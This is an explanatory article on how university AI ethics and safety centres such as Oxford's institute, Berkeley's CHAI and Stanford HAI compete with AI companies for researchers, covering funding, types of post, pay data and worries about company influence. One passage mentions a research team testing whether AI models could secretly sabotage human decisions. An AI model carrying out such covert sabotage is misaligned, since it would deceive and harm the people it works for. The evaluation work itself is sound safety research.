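# Recruiting AI researchers from industry into university ethics and safety research

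## University AI ethics and safety centres and the people they want to hire

Many universities now have a centre that mainly researches the ethics, fairness or safety of artificial intelligence (AI). AI ethics research concerns what AI systems and their makers ought to do, including questions of fairness, accountability and harm to particular groups. AI safety research is about keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it is technical, such as experiments on models or mathematical work on how a learning system will behave. The centres publish papers, train doctoral students, advise governments and run public events.

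The centres also compete for staff with technology companies, especially frontier companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which train the most capable AI models. These companies pay far more than universities and have far more computing power, meaning the processors and processor time needed to train, run and test a model. Universities can offer a purpose, some public influence, and the freedom to choose a topic and publish the results. Whether that persuades someone with a company offer depends a good deal on the person and the kind of job the centre can offer.

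### Three centres and their money

The Institute for Ethics in AI, part of the University of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, launched in 2021 with a donation from Stephen A. Schwarzman, co-founder of the investment firm Blackstone. Its model is medical ethics. Philosophers made a major contribution to that field 40 years ago, and the institute hopes to do the same for AI, according to its *About the Institute*. Its researchers work on human rights, governance, health and care, the family, and the differences between human and artificial intelligence. They also produce some apps and open-source code, but most of their work depends more on funding for salaries and seminar space than on computing power.

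Schwarzman's gifts to Oxford come to £185 million, as the Institute for Ethics in AI noted when it moved into its new home. They paid for the whole Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities, including its concert hall, and not just for the institute, which shares the building with English, history, music and other subjects. When the gift stood at £150 million, Times Higher Education's *Oxford receives £150 million gift to study humanities and AI* reported that it would also create new academic posts and scholarships.

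Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a technical safety group led by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook. It began in 2016 with a five-year grant of $5,555,550 from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. Russell already had about $2.1 million from other sources, some of it spread over ten years, but most of it was earmarked, and he did not plan to announce a centre without a good deal more. He estimated that CHAI could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and about $7 million a year later on, compared with the roughly $1.1 million a year the grant provided. Open Philanthropy made a long commitment partly because it expected this to make recruiting easier.

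Open Philanthropy later renewed its support for CHAI with $11,955,246 over another five years, or about $2.4 million a year. It also funded CHAI's work through a non-profit called the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. One such grant, of $250,000, was for the non-profit to hire more machine-learning engineers to work with CHAI. Another, of $1,126,160, went towards costs that a philosophy institute does not have. Open Philanthropy said it was for a computing cluster and a part-time administrator to maintain it.

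Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which opened in 2019, covers much more than ethics and safety. Its people also study the digital economy, health care and education. In May 2026 Stanford merged HAI with the university's data science initiative, which brought a large computing cluster. HAI brought a network of more than 400 scholars, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Merges AI and Data Science Efforts Under Single Institute* (2026).

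HAI's finances are the easiest of the three to examine because it publishes its accounts. Stanford HAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists income of $36.2 million for the 2025 financial year, with $30.3 million from gifts and other income, $4.6 million from endowment payouts and only $1.4 million from sponsored research. HAI spent $34.5 million, about a tenth of it on faculty fellows and research scholars, $12.6 million on research and $10.5 million on operations.

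Companies also contribute through a membership scheme, Stanford HAI's *Corporate Affiliate Program*, which intends to release any software as open source. A donor may restrict a gift to an area of research or a particular project, but Stanford HAI's *Fundraising Policy* bars donors from dictating topics or controlling what researchers publish. That rule matters for recruiting because centres advertise research freedom, which means little if funders can take it away.

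All three centres depend heavily on donors, which affects the jobs they can create. A five-year grant pays for jobs of up to five years. A permanent professorship needs an endowment, which the university invests, using the income to pay for the post. Stanford HAI's *Support HAI* lists a minimum of $6 million, plus $2 million to start the new professor's work. If the university pays out 5 percent a year, $6 million provides $300,000 a year towards the cost of one professor.

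### The posts a centre can offer

The most secure job on offer is a tenure-track post, which leads to a permanent professorship after review. The professors at all three centres belong to ordinary departments. Russell is in electrical engineering and computer sciences, and HAI's senior fellows are in computer science, law, business and several others. A centre making such an appointment will usually need a department that wants the same person. At Oxford the nearest equivalent is the associate professorship. In *Inaugural academic team appointed to Oxford University’s Institute for Ethics in AI*, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy named Carissa Véliz and Milo Phillips-Brown as associate professors in philosophy. Each also became a tutorial fellow of a college, which involves teaching undergraduates.

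A fixed-term research post ends with its grant. Research fellowships at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) run for two years, renewable up to three, and CHAI promises fellows "considerable freedom to pursue novel research projects". Applicants must have a doctorate or be about to get one, and must have a record of published research. More senior posts are not necessarily longer. In January 2026 CHAI advertised a one-year post for someone to lead several projects, set research directions and mentor doctoral students, with an extension if the work went well and the funding continued (UC Berkeley, *Assistant Research Scientist AI Safety Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

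CHAI uses "fellowship" for a full-time postdoctoral job, but the word more often means a looser tie to a centre for someone whose main work is elsewhere. The philosopher Seth Lazar, of the Australian National University, is a Distinguished Research Fellow at the Oxford institute and spent one term there as a visitor in 2023 (Lazar, *University of Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI*). This looser kind of fellowship costs a centre little and doesn't require anyone to resign from another job, but it doesn't give the centre a full-time researcher.

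The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) offers internships of 12 to 16 weeks. Professional software and machine-learning engineers can apply, as can undergraduates, provided they want to move into CHAI's kind of research. The internship is a sensible way to try out a new field, but it is less persuasive as a job offer to someone with a mortgage and a company salary.

A researcher can hold a joint appointment, with a university post and a company post at the same time. Pieter Abbeel, one of CHAI's founding faculty, is an example. In December 2025 Amazon put Abbeel in charge of its frontier model research team, and Fortune's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad* (2025) described Abbeel as still a Berkeley professor. According to Amazon, the team's job is to build the company's base model, so the role is much more than occasional consulting. A professor can also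 take leave, which means pausing university work while keeping the post.

### Three groups of recruits

Researchers "trained for industry" can mean new PhDs, current company staff, or academics who have already left for a company, and each group needs a different offer.

New PhDs with company offers have not yet left academia, so the university's task is to keep them. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Our People* gives some idea of where such researchers go. It lists 22 alumni, most of them former doctoral students. Seven are at Google, OpenAI or Meta, five are assistant professors at places such as MIT, Stanford and Princeton, and another five work for non-profits. The group is tiny and some entries are years old, so the proportions don't mean much. Still, at least as many of this AI safety centre's alumni have gone to large AI companies as have become professors.

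Researchers and engineers now at companies may never have planned on a university career. Ian Baker, whose earlier jobs included building machine-learning infrastructure at Dropbox, joined CHAI as a research engineer to bring industry's software practices to academic work. Cody Wild worked as a data scientist at two companies, was a research engineer at CHAI from 2018 to 2021, and then went to Google. Both came to Berkeley in engineering roles, probably because universities choose professors largely on their publications, and a person whose employer keeps research private will have few.

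Former academics usually have the publications and know what university life is like, but they also had reasons for leaving. Anca Dragan, another of CHAI's founding faculty, took leave from Berkeley to direct AI safety and alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. Dragan explained in *Optimized Misalignment* that AI was growing more capable and it was time to contribute "in industry as well". A higher salary at Berkeley would not have addressed that reason. CHAI's advertisement for research fellows lists Russell, Abbeel and Dragan as the faculty they will work with, and two of the three have taken senior jobs at companies.

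Some researchers return to universities after working in industry. Jaime Fernández Fisac finished a doctorate at CHAI, worked as a research scientist at the self-driving car company Waymo, and then became an assistant professor at Princeton. A reader commenting on Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* (2026) mentions the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong, who spent some time in industry and has since returned to an academic job.

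### Why a philosopher's choice differs from an engineer's

A machine-learning researcher with good publications has many outside options (jobs they could take instead of their present one), and most pay better than a university. Philosophers and social scientists have traditionally had few, at least in AI. Their alternative to a post at an ethics centre is most likely a post at another university or a series of short contracts.

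Mohammad, Detrow and Yu (2026), in *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models*, reported in July that a growing number of AI companies were recruiting philosophers. The month before, the University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026) quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying of philosophers, "We've just hired a whole bunch of them". Semafor's *AI revolution boosts work for philosophers* quoted a philosophy graduate who thought it "probably the best time to be a philosopher since Aristotle". The University of Richmond's *Why Are Big AI Labs Hiring So Many Philosophers?* (2026), which summarises an *Economist* article, reports that some philosophers get company offers before they graduate.

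AI companies' known hires of philosophers are fewer than the excitement about them suggests. The main list at Daily Nous, a news site for academic philosophers, has five names at Anthropic and five at Google DeepMind. Readers added more in the comments, and the list was never meant to be a census, but even several times that many would be few compared with the number of philosophers who look for academic work each year. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* reports a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company "employed" hundreds of moral philosophers while it was writing rules for ChatGPT. Moneywise's *Don't learn to code! AI will take your job* says the company "consulted" them, which is a much weaker claim. The University of Richmond's summary also reports that philosophy graduates had lower unemployment than computer science graduates in 2024, but that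 figure covers graduates in every kind of job, so it is very little evidence about offers to researchers.

One commenter at Daily Nous, about to finish a doctorate in AI ethics and governance, had looked for work at AI companies and found that most jobs required hands-on programming. This suggests that job prospects at these companies depend more on whether someone can build and test models than on whether they work in ethics or safety. Smitha Milli, a CHAI alum who measures the social effects of recommendation algorithms, has a doctorate in electrical engineering and computer sciences and works at Meta. A political scientist who studies AI safety regulation may have fewer companies to choose from than Milli did.

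Véliz moved to the Oxford institute from a research fellowship elsewhere in the university, and Phillips-Brown came from MIT. The institute's first two postdoctoral fellows also came from academic institutions, one of them another Oxford institute. They may well have cared about its mission, but their arrival doesn't show that the mission outweighed a company salary, since there is no sign that anyone offered them one. Testing that fairly would require recruits who could have taken either a university or a company job.

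### Four positions and three questions of fact

Optimists think universities can recruit by offering purpose and freedom, because enough researchers care what their work is for to accept less money. Sceptics reply that researchers' choices depend on pay and computing power, and that a sense of mission will not keep someone who could earn several times as much and run far larger experiments elsewhere. Others think the most useful safety work happens inside companies, close to the newest models, which would make a sense of purpose a reason to stay in industry. Still others say that some researchers are willing to move, but universities have too few suitable posts.

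Much of this disagreement is about facts, including how much researchers will give up for work they find meaningful, who moves between companies and universities and in which direction, and where members of company ethics and safety teams go when they become unhappy enough to leave.

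## The case that universities can recruit by offering purpose and freedom

Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, and Bruce Schneier, who writes about computer security, made the fullest recent argument for this view in *Nature* in February 2026. In *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future of Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026), they tell universities to stop chasing company salaries and compete on "the integrity of their missions and the equitableness of their institutions". They discuss AI research in general, and they fear that universities will lose the people who follow their curiosity and can criticise the technology from outside.

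Sanders and Schneier argue that teams do most of the important work in science. They reject the belief, common in the software industry, that one brilliant engineer is worth ten ordinary ones. That belief helps to explain offers like the $250 million over four years that Meta reportedly made to a single researcher. They cite a study of papers from 1900 to 2011 in which larger collaborations had more impact, and another which found that Nobel laureates publish with bigger teams than they used to. This is decent evidence for building strong teams, but companies can build them too. Sanders and Schneier themselves include Google DeepMind among their examples of strong institutions, for its work on predicting protein structures.

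### The three strategies

The first strategy is to work openly for the public interest. Sanders and Schneier hold up Apertus as an example. It is a large language model (a system that learns to write from a huge body of text) built by two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, but keep the training data private. The Apertus team released the weights, data, code and training methods. They also left out text from websites whose owners had opted out, even when older collections already contained it. Sanders and Schneier like the project's modest aim of building a trustworthy model for industry and public administration that also works in local European languages.

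The project has continued since the essay came out. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a version from October that also handles images and sound. All 23 members of the core team are at ETH Zurich or EPFL, and dozens of other people contributed. The team admits that fully open models are still less capable than those whose developers release only the weights. This might put off a researcher who mainly wants to work on the best systems.

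Apertus shows that universities can gather a large technical team around a public project. It is weaker evidence about recruitment, because nobody has reported how many of the team turned down company jobs. The project also had far more computing power than most centres can offer, which may have attracted some of the team more than the mission did. The report on the first version, *Apertus* (2025), acknowledges a grant from the supercomputing centre for work on Alps, its main machine. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, says this publicly funded equipment directly prompted the project.

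The second strategy, which concerns careers and pay within the university, is to build stronger networks of researchers, from undergraduates to senior professors, who work on shared projects. Sanders and Schneier would also raise doctoral stipends and postdoctoral salaries and limit pay growth for high-profile professors, an approach they describe as the opposite of what big technology companies do.

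The third is to offer intellectual and civic rewards. Sanders and Schneier want tenure and promotion committees to give credit for advising governments, explaining research to the public, maintaining free software and helping non-profits. They also want universities to protect researchers from corporate and political interference. That may be hard to promise in the United States, where they note that universities have lost a great deal of federal funding and face threats of investigation.

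### What a university has to offer

Others had made parts of this case years earlier. Times Higher Education's *Universities told to be AI's ethical watchdogs* (2019) quoted Kate Devlin of King's College London: "Universities can't compete with the salaries, the free beer and the beanbag chairs." She expected Silicon Valley to lead in developing AI but thought Britain and its universities could lead in ethics. In Times Higher Education's *Academic minds ‘vital’ as fears grow over ‘out of control’ AI* (2023), Carissa Véliz of the Oxford institute argued that independent experts can "speak truth to power" in a way that people with commercial interests can't.

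Devlin and Véliz were discussing what universities are good for, not whom they can hire, and Devlin said academics were already leaving for industry. Still, their claims and the *Nature* essay together suggest what a centre could include in a job offer.

The most obvious freedom universities can offer is the choice of research question. Itegbeyogene Patrick Ezekiel, writing for the higher-education site Wonkhe, argues that the need for profit pushes company researchers towards projects that pay off in the short or medium term. Ezekiel also cites an AI expert at University College London who had heard from industry leaders that they don't have time for long-term research.

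David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, has used this freedom. He spent a year and a half at Anthropic, leading a team that tested whether AI models could secretly sabotage human decisions, then returned to Toronto. "I have a lot of freedom. I have tenure," he told the interviewer Daniel Filan (2025) in *David Duvenaud on Sabotage Evaluations and the Post-AGI Future*. Anthropic by then had plenty of capable people working on making AI systems behave as intended. Duvenaud wanted to work on the more neglected question of what happens to people if the systems do behave as intended but human work is no longer needed. That research has no obvious use in a company's products. But Duvenaud was already a professor at Toronto and was on sabbatical while at Anthropic, so Toronto didn't have to recruit him.

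Freedom also depends on the post. A tenured professor has a lot, while a postdoc on somebody else's grant may have very little. Professors need grants too, and a reader commenting on *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* at Schneier on Security complained that grant committees fail to recognise new ideas and favour work that researchers can plan in advance.

A university researcher can also publish without asking an employer's permission. According to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025), company scientists generally sign confidentiality agreements and need approval before they publish. Approval may come easily, and Duvenaud's team at Anthropic did publish its sabotage tests, but it is less certain when the results embarrass the company. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress internal documents to support their claim that the company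 had hidden research on risks to children. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy.

For an ethics researcher, the freedom to criticise companies may matter more than the freedom to choose a topic. A professor can call for a company's product to be banned and keep their job, which an employee of that company probably couldn't do.

Teaching doesn't appeal to everyone, but it lets a researcher build up a field, since doctoral students go on to do their own research. When Duvenaud and a Toronto colleague, Roger Grosse, decided around 2017 to work on AI safety, both took on doctoral students. A university also has lawyers, psychologists and philosophers on the same campus, who can help with questions that a computer scientist can't answer alone.

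Credit for public service is the least secure part of the offer. Sanders and Schneier say universities should reward it, which suggests that many don't yet. A junior researcher who spends a year advising a government risks being passed over for promotion if the committee mainly counts papers.

### Whether enough people would come

Researchers may value all of this and still turn down a university salary. Universities already offered freedom when, on Sanders and Schneier's own evidence, AI researchers were leaving in growing numbers. The young and highly cited were especially likely to go. Education Research Report's *Universities Are Struggling to Keep AI Talent* (2026) summarises a study of 42,000 AI researchers, in which those who moved to industry published less and patented more.

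Matt Welsh had tenure at Harvard when he left for Google in 2010. In *Why I'm leaving Harvard* (Welsh, 2010), he had no complaints about the university and gave a single reason: "I simply love work I'm doing at Google". The technology researcher danah boyd went the other way in 2024, from Microsoft Research to Cornell, after almost 16 years. In announcing the move, boyd still professed love for Microsoft Research (*I’m joining the Cornell faculty!*, boyd, 2024). Both were happy where they were, and a general statement about what researchers value would not have predicted either move.

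Companies can also offer some of the same freedom. Sanders and Schneier cite evidence that research jobs which allow publication attract people at salaries about 20 percent lower, but that evidence compares jobs within industry, so companies can also recruit for less by letting their staff publish.

The optimists can fairly reply that a centre needs only a few people. Suppose 200 company researchers have the skills that centres want, and only ten of them, or 5 percent, would take a university salary in return for more freedom. One well-known centre would have no trouble filling two vacancies, but twenty centres with two vacancies each would fill at most a quarter of them. The numbers are invented, but they show how an appeal to purpose could work well for Berkeley or Oxford and still fail as a plan for universities in general. The ten would also have to be free in the right year and willing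 to live in the right city.

### Whether more equal pay would help

Sanders and Schneier's proposal on pay looks strongest for junior staff. A $6 million endowment might produce $300,000 a year, which would add $30,000 to the salaries of ten postdocs, enough to change some people's minds. According to Education Research Report, the top 1 percent of publishing scientists in industry earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, so giving the whole $300,000 to one professor would close only a fifth of the gap. A university that can't match industry pay for top researchers may as well spend the money on junior staff, where it would make more difference.

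Most senior researchers, however, are not in the top 1 percent. Some will have a company offer only moderately better than their university salary, and a raise might keep them. A limit on senior pay would prevent the university from offering that raise. It would also make it easier for universities without a limit to hire away professors who want more money.

Losing senior people makes it harder to hire junior ones, since postdocs choose a centre partly for the person they will work with. Another of Schneier's readers compared this to football, where Cristiano Ronaldo earns a great deal because a player like him improves the whole team. The same reader suspected that AI researchers leave universities for the most advanced work as well as for the money, and more equal pay would not remove the first reason.

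Sanders and Schneier cite research on team size and on growing pay inequality in universities, but no study of a university that levelled its pay and then tried to hire. Raising junior salaries seems the safer half of their proposal. Limiting senior salaries would be a real risk for a centre that is short of supervisors.

### How much university research depends on company money

Freedom to criticise companies is worth less if those companies pay for the research. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), the best-known attempt to measure this problem, compares technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's funding of health research. The title refers to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry scheme to recruit friendly scientists.

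Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla searched websites and CVs to see which of the 267 tenure-track research professors in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto had ever won a grant or award from any of 14 technology companies. They then repeated the count, adding professors who had received company funding during graduate study or had ever worked for one of the companies, including as interns or consultants.

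Among professors whose funding the Abdallas could establish, 52 percent (77 of 149) had received company money directly and 84 percent (125 of 148) had some financial tie. For professors who had published at least one paper on AI ethics or fairness between January 2015 and April 2020, the figures were 58 percent (19 of 33) and 97 percent (32 of 33).

A single internship as a student was enough to count toward the 97 percent, so the figure doesn't mean that companies were paying for nearly all AI ethics research. The percentages also leave out everyone whose funding the Abdallas couldn't establish, including 16 of the 49 ethics authors. Of all 49, 39 percent had known direct funding and 65 percent had some known tie. These are minimum figures, since some of the 16 probably had company money too.

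Professors who worked on ethics were not unusually dependent on direct funding, since the rate for all AI professors with known funding was also 58 percent (48 of 83). The study covered only computer scientists at four elite universities, so it provides little evidence about philosophers at Oxford, for example.

LawZero's *David Duvenaud* lists a Google Faculty Award, so Duvenaud would count as company-funded under the Abdallas' definition. Mohamed Abdalla, who interned at Google, would count under the broader definition. Neither case suggests that company money prevents independent work. The Abdallas don't accuse individual researchers of dishonesty, and they say they can't prove that companies intend to influence universities. They worry that people who depend on a funder will gradually adjust their questions to suit it.

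A company can influence a field even if no researcher changes their work to please it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how it can fund scientists whose honest work already suits it, without interfering. Those scientists then publish more, win promotion and become the field's senior figures. A company can also fund sound research that draws attention away from its products. Soft-drink companies, for example, have funded studies of exercise and obesity. A critic of the company might never be censored but still have a smaller laboratory than colleagues whose topics suit the company better.

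*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) gives more recent figures on AI research, based on about 49,800 papers at ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 10 percent of papers acknowledged company funding and 51 percent acknowledged public or non-profit funding. The company share peaked at 11 percent in 2020 and fell to 9 percent in 2022.

These numbers are much lower than the Abdallas' mainly because the Abdallas counted any professor who had ever won a company grant, while Gnewuch and Ruas counted only papers that acknowledged company money. Their method misses undeclared funding, and their data stop in 2022, before much of the recent boom in AI spending. Even so, public and charitable funders supported about five times as many of these papers as companies did, which is encouraging for the optimists. Twelve percent of company-funded papers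 were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of papers with other funding. That could reflect the companies' influence, or just their habit of backing researchers who were already successful.

### Whether disclosure and mixed funding protect independence

Many academics think that good rules make company money acceptable. The Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), a leading meeting for research on the social effects of AI, has had to work out such rules in detail. *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (Barocas and Hildebrandt, 2023) reports that companies provided 71 percent of the conference's $365,000 in sponsorship in 2022 and foundations provided the rest.

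FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy* gives sponsors no say over papers or speakers. All their money goes into a single fund, and they can't earmark it. For its 2023 conference, FAccT also required authors to name their funders and explain each one's role in designing the study, analysing the data and approving the manuscript.

Barocas and Hildebrandt went further, recommending that the conference publish the amount each sponsor gives, limit any one sponsor to 20 percent of the total, and set quotas for money from industry, government, foundations and universities. They also proposed that registration fees cover all the essential costs, so that the conference could go ahead without sponsors. This would not have been easy, because in 2022 the essentials cost almost $200,000 more than the fees brought in.

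A university centre could pay its permanent staff from an endowment or the university's own budget and use company gifts only for extras. It could then lose a company donor and still pay those staff. Someone considering joining a centre to criticise AI companies would do well to ask who pays the salaries and how much of the centre's funding comes from its largest donor.

Avoiding company money doesn't guarantee independence. Barocas and Hildebrandt point out that foundations often owe their wealth to the technology industry and invest in the companies that a conference might want to avoid. Véliz values Schwarzman's gift to the Oxford institute because it creates no financial tie to an AI company. That is an advantage over a grant from Google, although an investor like Schwarzman may well have money in AI too.

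It can also be hard to decide which companies to refuse. FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship in March 2021 after the company fired two of its leading AI ethics researchers. CITP Blog's *Recommendations for introducing greater safeguards and transparency into CS conference funding* notes that the conference still took money that year from DeepMind, which has the same parent company as Google. In 2022 the conference's steering committee turned down Google and Meta, but DeepMind gave $75,000.

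The Abdallas object to relying on disclosure at all, because they think it reveals a conflict of interest without removing it. They believe people who study the effects of a company's technology should be financially independent of that company. One alternative they raise is for companies to give money to national funding bodies or whole departments instead of individual researchers. They accept that complete separation may be impossible.

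Disclosure also fails when people leave out their company affiliations. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article with 17 authors, didn't mention the company affiliations of five of them.

The most thorough evidence on disclosure of industry ties comes from research on social media. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature* and other leading journals. Forty-nine percent had an author with recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft that the journals' disclosure rules cover, but only 20 percent revealed a company link anywhere in the article. Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42 percent had such ties. AI researchers may be better at disclosure, but the rules often failed here even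 though the journals were prestigious and their rules were clear.

Only 21 percent of the 1,210 authors in the same study had company ties, which is some comfort to a researcher who wants independent colleagues. A tenth of the authors received 79 percent of the company support. But that group included many of the field's leading names, and authors who wrote six or more of these articles almost always had a company tie.

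## The case that pay and computing power decide

Companies were hiring AI researchers away from universities long before Meta reportedly offered one of them $250 million. Two cases from the 2010s help explain why sceptics doubt that a sense of purpose can outweigh pay and computing power. A leading professor wanted bigger computers in one case, and a company offered robotics staff far more money in the other.

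### Hinton and Uber

In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, started a company with two of his graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. They worked on neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. The students had built one that was much better than earlier systems at recognising objects in images. Google bought the company in March 2013 without disclosing the price, according to the University of Toronto's *Google acquires U of T neural networks company*. The journalist Cade Metz reported in *Genius Makers* (2021) that the price was $44 million.

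Search Engine Roundtable's *Google To Expand Knowledge Graph Through Hire Of Geoffrey Hinton* (2013) reproduces a note in which Hinton looked forward to seeing "what we can do with very large-scale computation". The note also praised Google's engineers, so he was moving for colleagues as well as computing power. The $44 million at stake may well have mattered too.

Toronto lost only part of Hinton's time to Google. He worked there half-time from 2013 to 2023, according to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey E Hinton*, and kept his graduate students at the university, with some support from Google. Krizhevsky and Sutskever, who had no professorships to keep, both moved to the company.

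Uber recruited researchers from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh mostly through pay. Early in 2015 the ride-hailing company announced a research partnership with the university. It then hired 40 of the just over 100 staff at the university's National Robotics Engineering Center to work on self-driving cars. Kell (2015), in *This may be Uber's most controversial move yet*, counted six principal investigators (the scientists who lead funded projects) and 34 engineers among them. Uber doubled salaries and paid bonuses in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Inside Higher Ed. Its new laboratory was also in Pittsburgh, so the recruits did not have to relocate.

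The centre's projects had brought in an average of $27 million a year before the departures. Reuters' *One Year After Announcing Pact, the Uber-Carnegie Mellon Partnership Is Stalled* (2016) gave a projection of $14 million for the following year. The projected drop was almost half, although the centre lost well under half its staff, because some of those who left had led the projects that brought in the money. An AI safety centre that depends on grants to a few senior people could lose income in the same way.

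Carnegie Mellon recovered some of the loss. It expected the centre's income to rise to $17 million the next year, and Uber gave the university $5.5 million for a professorship and doctoral students. Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science, recalled "a tough period of three weeks" in TribLIVE's *Carnegie Mellon not worried as Uber hires away 40 from robotics center*, but a year later told Reuters he was "very happy how this all ended out". But Carnegie Mellon was one of the world's top universities for robotics, and a small ethics centre would have fewer remaining staff to rely on.

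Neither case directly tests whether moral purpose keeps researchers from leaving. Hinton's students and the Pittsburgh engineers worked on image recognition and robots, and there is no sign that they chose those subjects for moral reasons. People who work on AI safety because they fear a disaster might need a bigger raise to leave, or might not leave at all.

### Twenty years of pay records

The best evidence on pay comes from *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), the study of 42,000 AI researchers that Education Research Report summarises. The four economists linked academic papers to US Census Bureau records of where people work and what they earn. Most earlier studies tracked researchers through surveys or publications. Publications are a poor guide to people who join companies, because many of them stop publishing.

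The economists took each author's name and institution from a large database of papers, then searched government records for people with that name within 50 miles of the institution. If several people fit, they used job records to find the one who had worked at the institution within two years of the paper. They matched 63 percent of the author-paper pairs.

Two of their definitions matter for ethics and safety centres. An AI researcher is someone who publishes most often in one of seven technical fields, such as machine learning or computer vision, so most philosophers and lawyers are left out. "Industry" means almost any employer that isn't a college or university, so someone who leaves Berkeley for a non-profit safety group counts as having gone to industry.

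The table shows Akcigit and colleagues' findings on the best-paid researchers, in 2015 dollars. Each figure is roughly the lowest pay in the group, not the average.

| Group | Industry, 2001 | Industry, 2021 | Academia, 2001 | Academia, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 percent | $595,000 | $1.94 million | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Top 10 percent | $236,300 | $517,300 | $183,500 | $185,700 |

For the top 1 percent, the pay gap between industry and academia grew from $294,000 to about $1.5 million. For the top 10 percent, it grew from about $53,000 to $332,000, and academic pay at that level hardly changed in 20 years.

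The gap between industry and academic pay was much smaller for ordinary researchers. Between 2011 and 2021, men averaged $158,000 in industry and $93,000 in academia, while women averaged $113,000 and $77,000. A university that wanted a good research engineer rather than a star was typically short by tens of thousands of dollars a year, which some centres could cover.

These comparisons don't show what one person would gain by moving, since companies may hire people who would earn more anywhere. To get closer to an answer, the economists compared researchers who left for industry with researchers of the same age and field who changed jobs within academia, so both groups had shown they were willing to move. Three years later, the pay of those who went to industry had risen 63 percent relative to the others. For scientists in general, the figure was 23 percent.

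The 63 percent figure is probably a better guide to a postdoc's choice than to a tenured professor's. Before they moved, the people who went to industry were earning roughly a third less, on average, than those who changed jobs within academia, which suggests that many were junior.

The data stop in 2021, before ChatGPT and the bidding for researchers that followed. They include income from exercised stock options, but not unexercised options or any later rise in the value of shares, so top industry pay was probably higher than the table shows. They also omit most consulting fees, so some professors earned more than the data show.

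Average academic pay for AI researchers fell by 22 percent after inflation, partly because the field had taken on more doctoral students and part-time lecturers, who earn less. Faculty pay across all subjects was almost flat over the same period.

Departures from universities rose as the pay gap widened, but that doesn't prove that pay caused them. The companies raising salaries were also buying huge numbers of chips, so payroll records can't separate the effect of pay from the effect of computing power.

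### Offers in 2025 and 2026

The largest recent offers went to a handful of people. In 2025 Meta offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher who had co-founded a start-up, about $125 million in shares and cash over four years, according to The Star's *AI researchers are negotiating US$250mil pay packages. Just like NBA stars* (2025). When that didn't persuade him, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, raised the offer to $250 million and Deitke accepted, according to Newser's *Bidding Wars for AI's Top Talent Would Make an NBA Star Blush*.

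Such figures warrant some caution. Zuckerberg said that many of the reported numbers were inaccurate (*Why AI superathletes could be winning $100 million bonuses in Silicon Valley*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025), and a Meta spokesperson denied reports of $300 million packages (*Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*).

Even if the numbers are right, a university ethics centre can learn very little from them about the competition it faces. Companies made these offers to founders and leading model builders whom their rivals also wanted. No centre would have matched Deitke's $250 million offer, and most of the people a centre might hire will never receive one like it.

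Experienced researchers at the main AI companies are a step below the superstars. Fortune (2025) quoted the investor Deedy Das, who had heard that Zuckerberg was promising potential recruits at least $2 million a year, mostly in shares. Das later put some offers at more than $10 million a year. The best specialists in China can earn 20 million yuan, or about $2.8 million, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). In Israel, Globes' *AI researchers command lavish salaries* (2026) reports salaries of up to 90,000 shekels a month, plus stock options.

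New PhDs matter more to most centres, since they are the usual candidates for research fellowships. Sternlicht (2025), in *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs*, cites a department chair's account of a University of Chicago student with no professional experience who left a doctorate for a "high six-figure" offer from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Sternlicht also reports that professors average $155,000 a year and that people with doctorates can earn up to five times as much in corporate research, which would be about $775,000.

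At that rate, a new PhD who spent three years on a university salary of $155,000 would give up almost $1.9 million before tax. Most postdocs earn less than professors, so a postdoc could give up more. But that rate is the top of the range, and a new PhD in AI policy is unlikely to get such an offer.

Shares can make it harder for a centre to recruit people who already work at companies. An employee who resigns usually loses any unvested shares, which the company has promised but not yet handed over. Staff have another reason to wait before leaving if their company is about to sell shares to the public. Sarah Soule, dean of Stanford's business school, worries that such sales, and the companies' data and computing power, will draw professors away, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026). Two of Soule's professors are away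 from Stanford this year.

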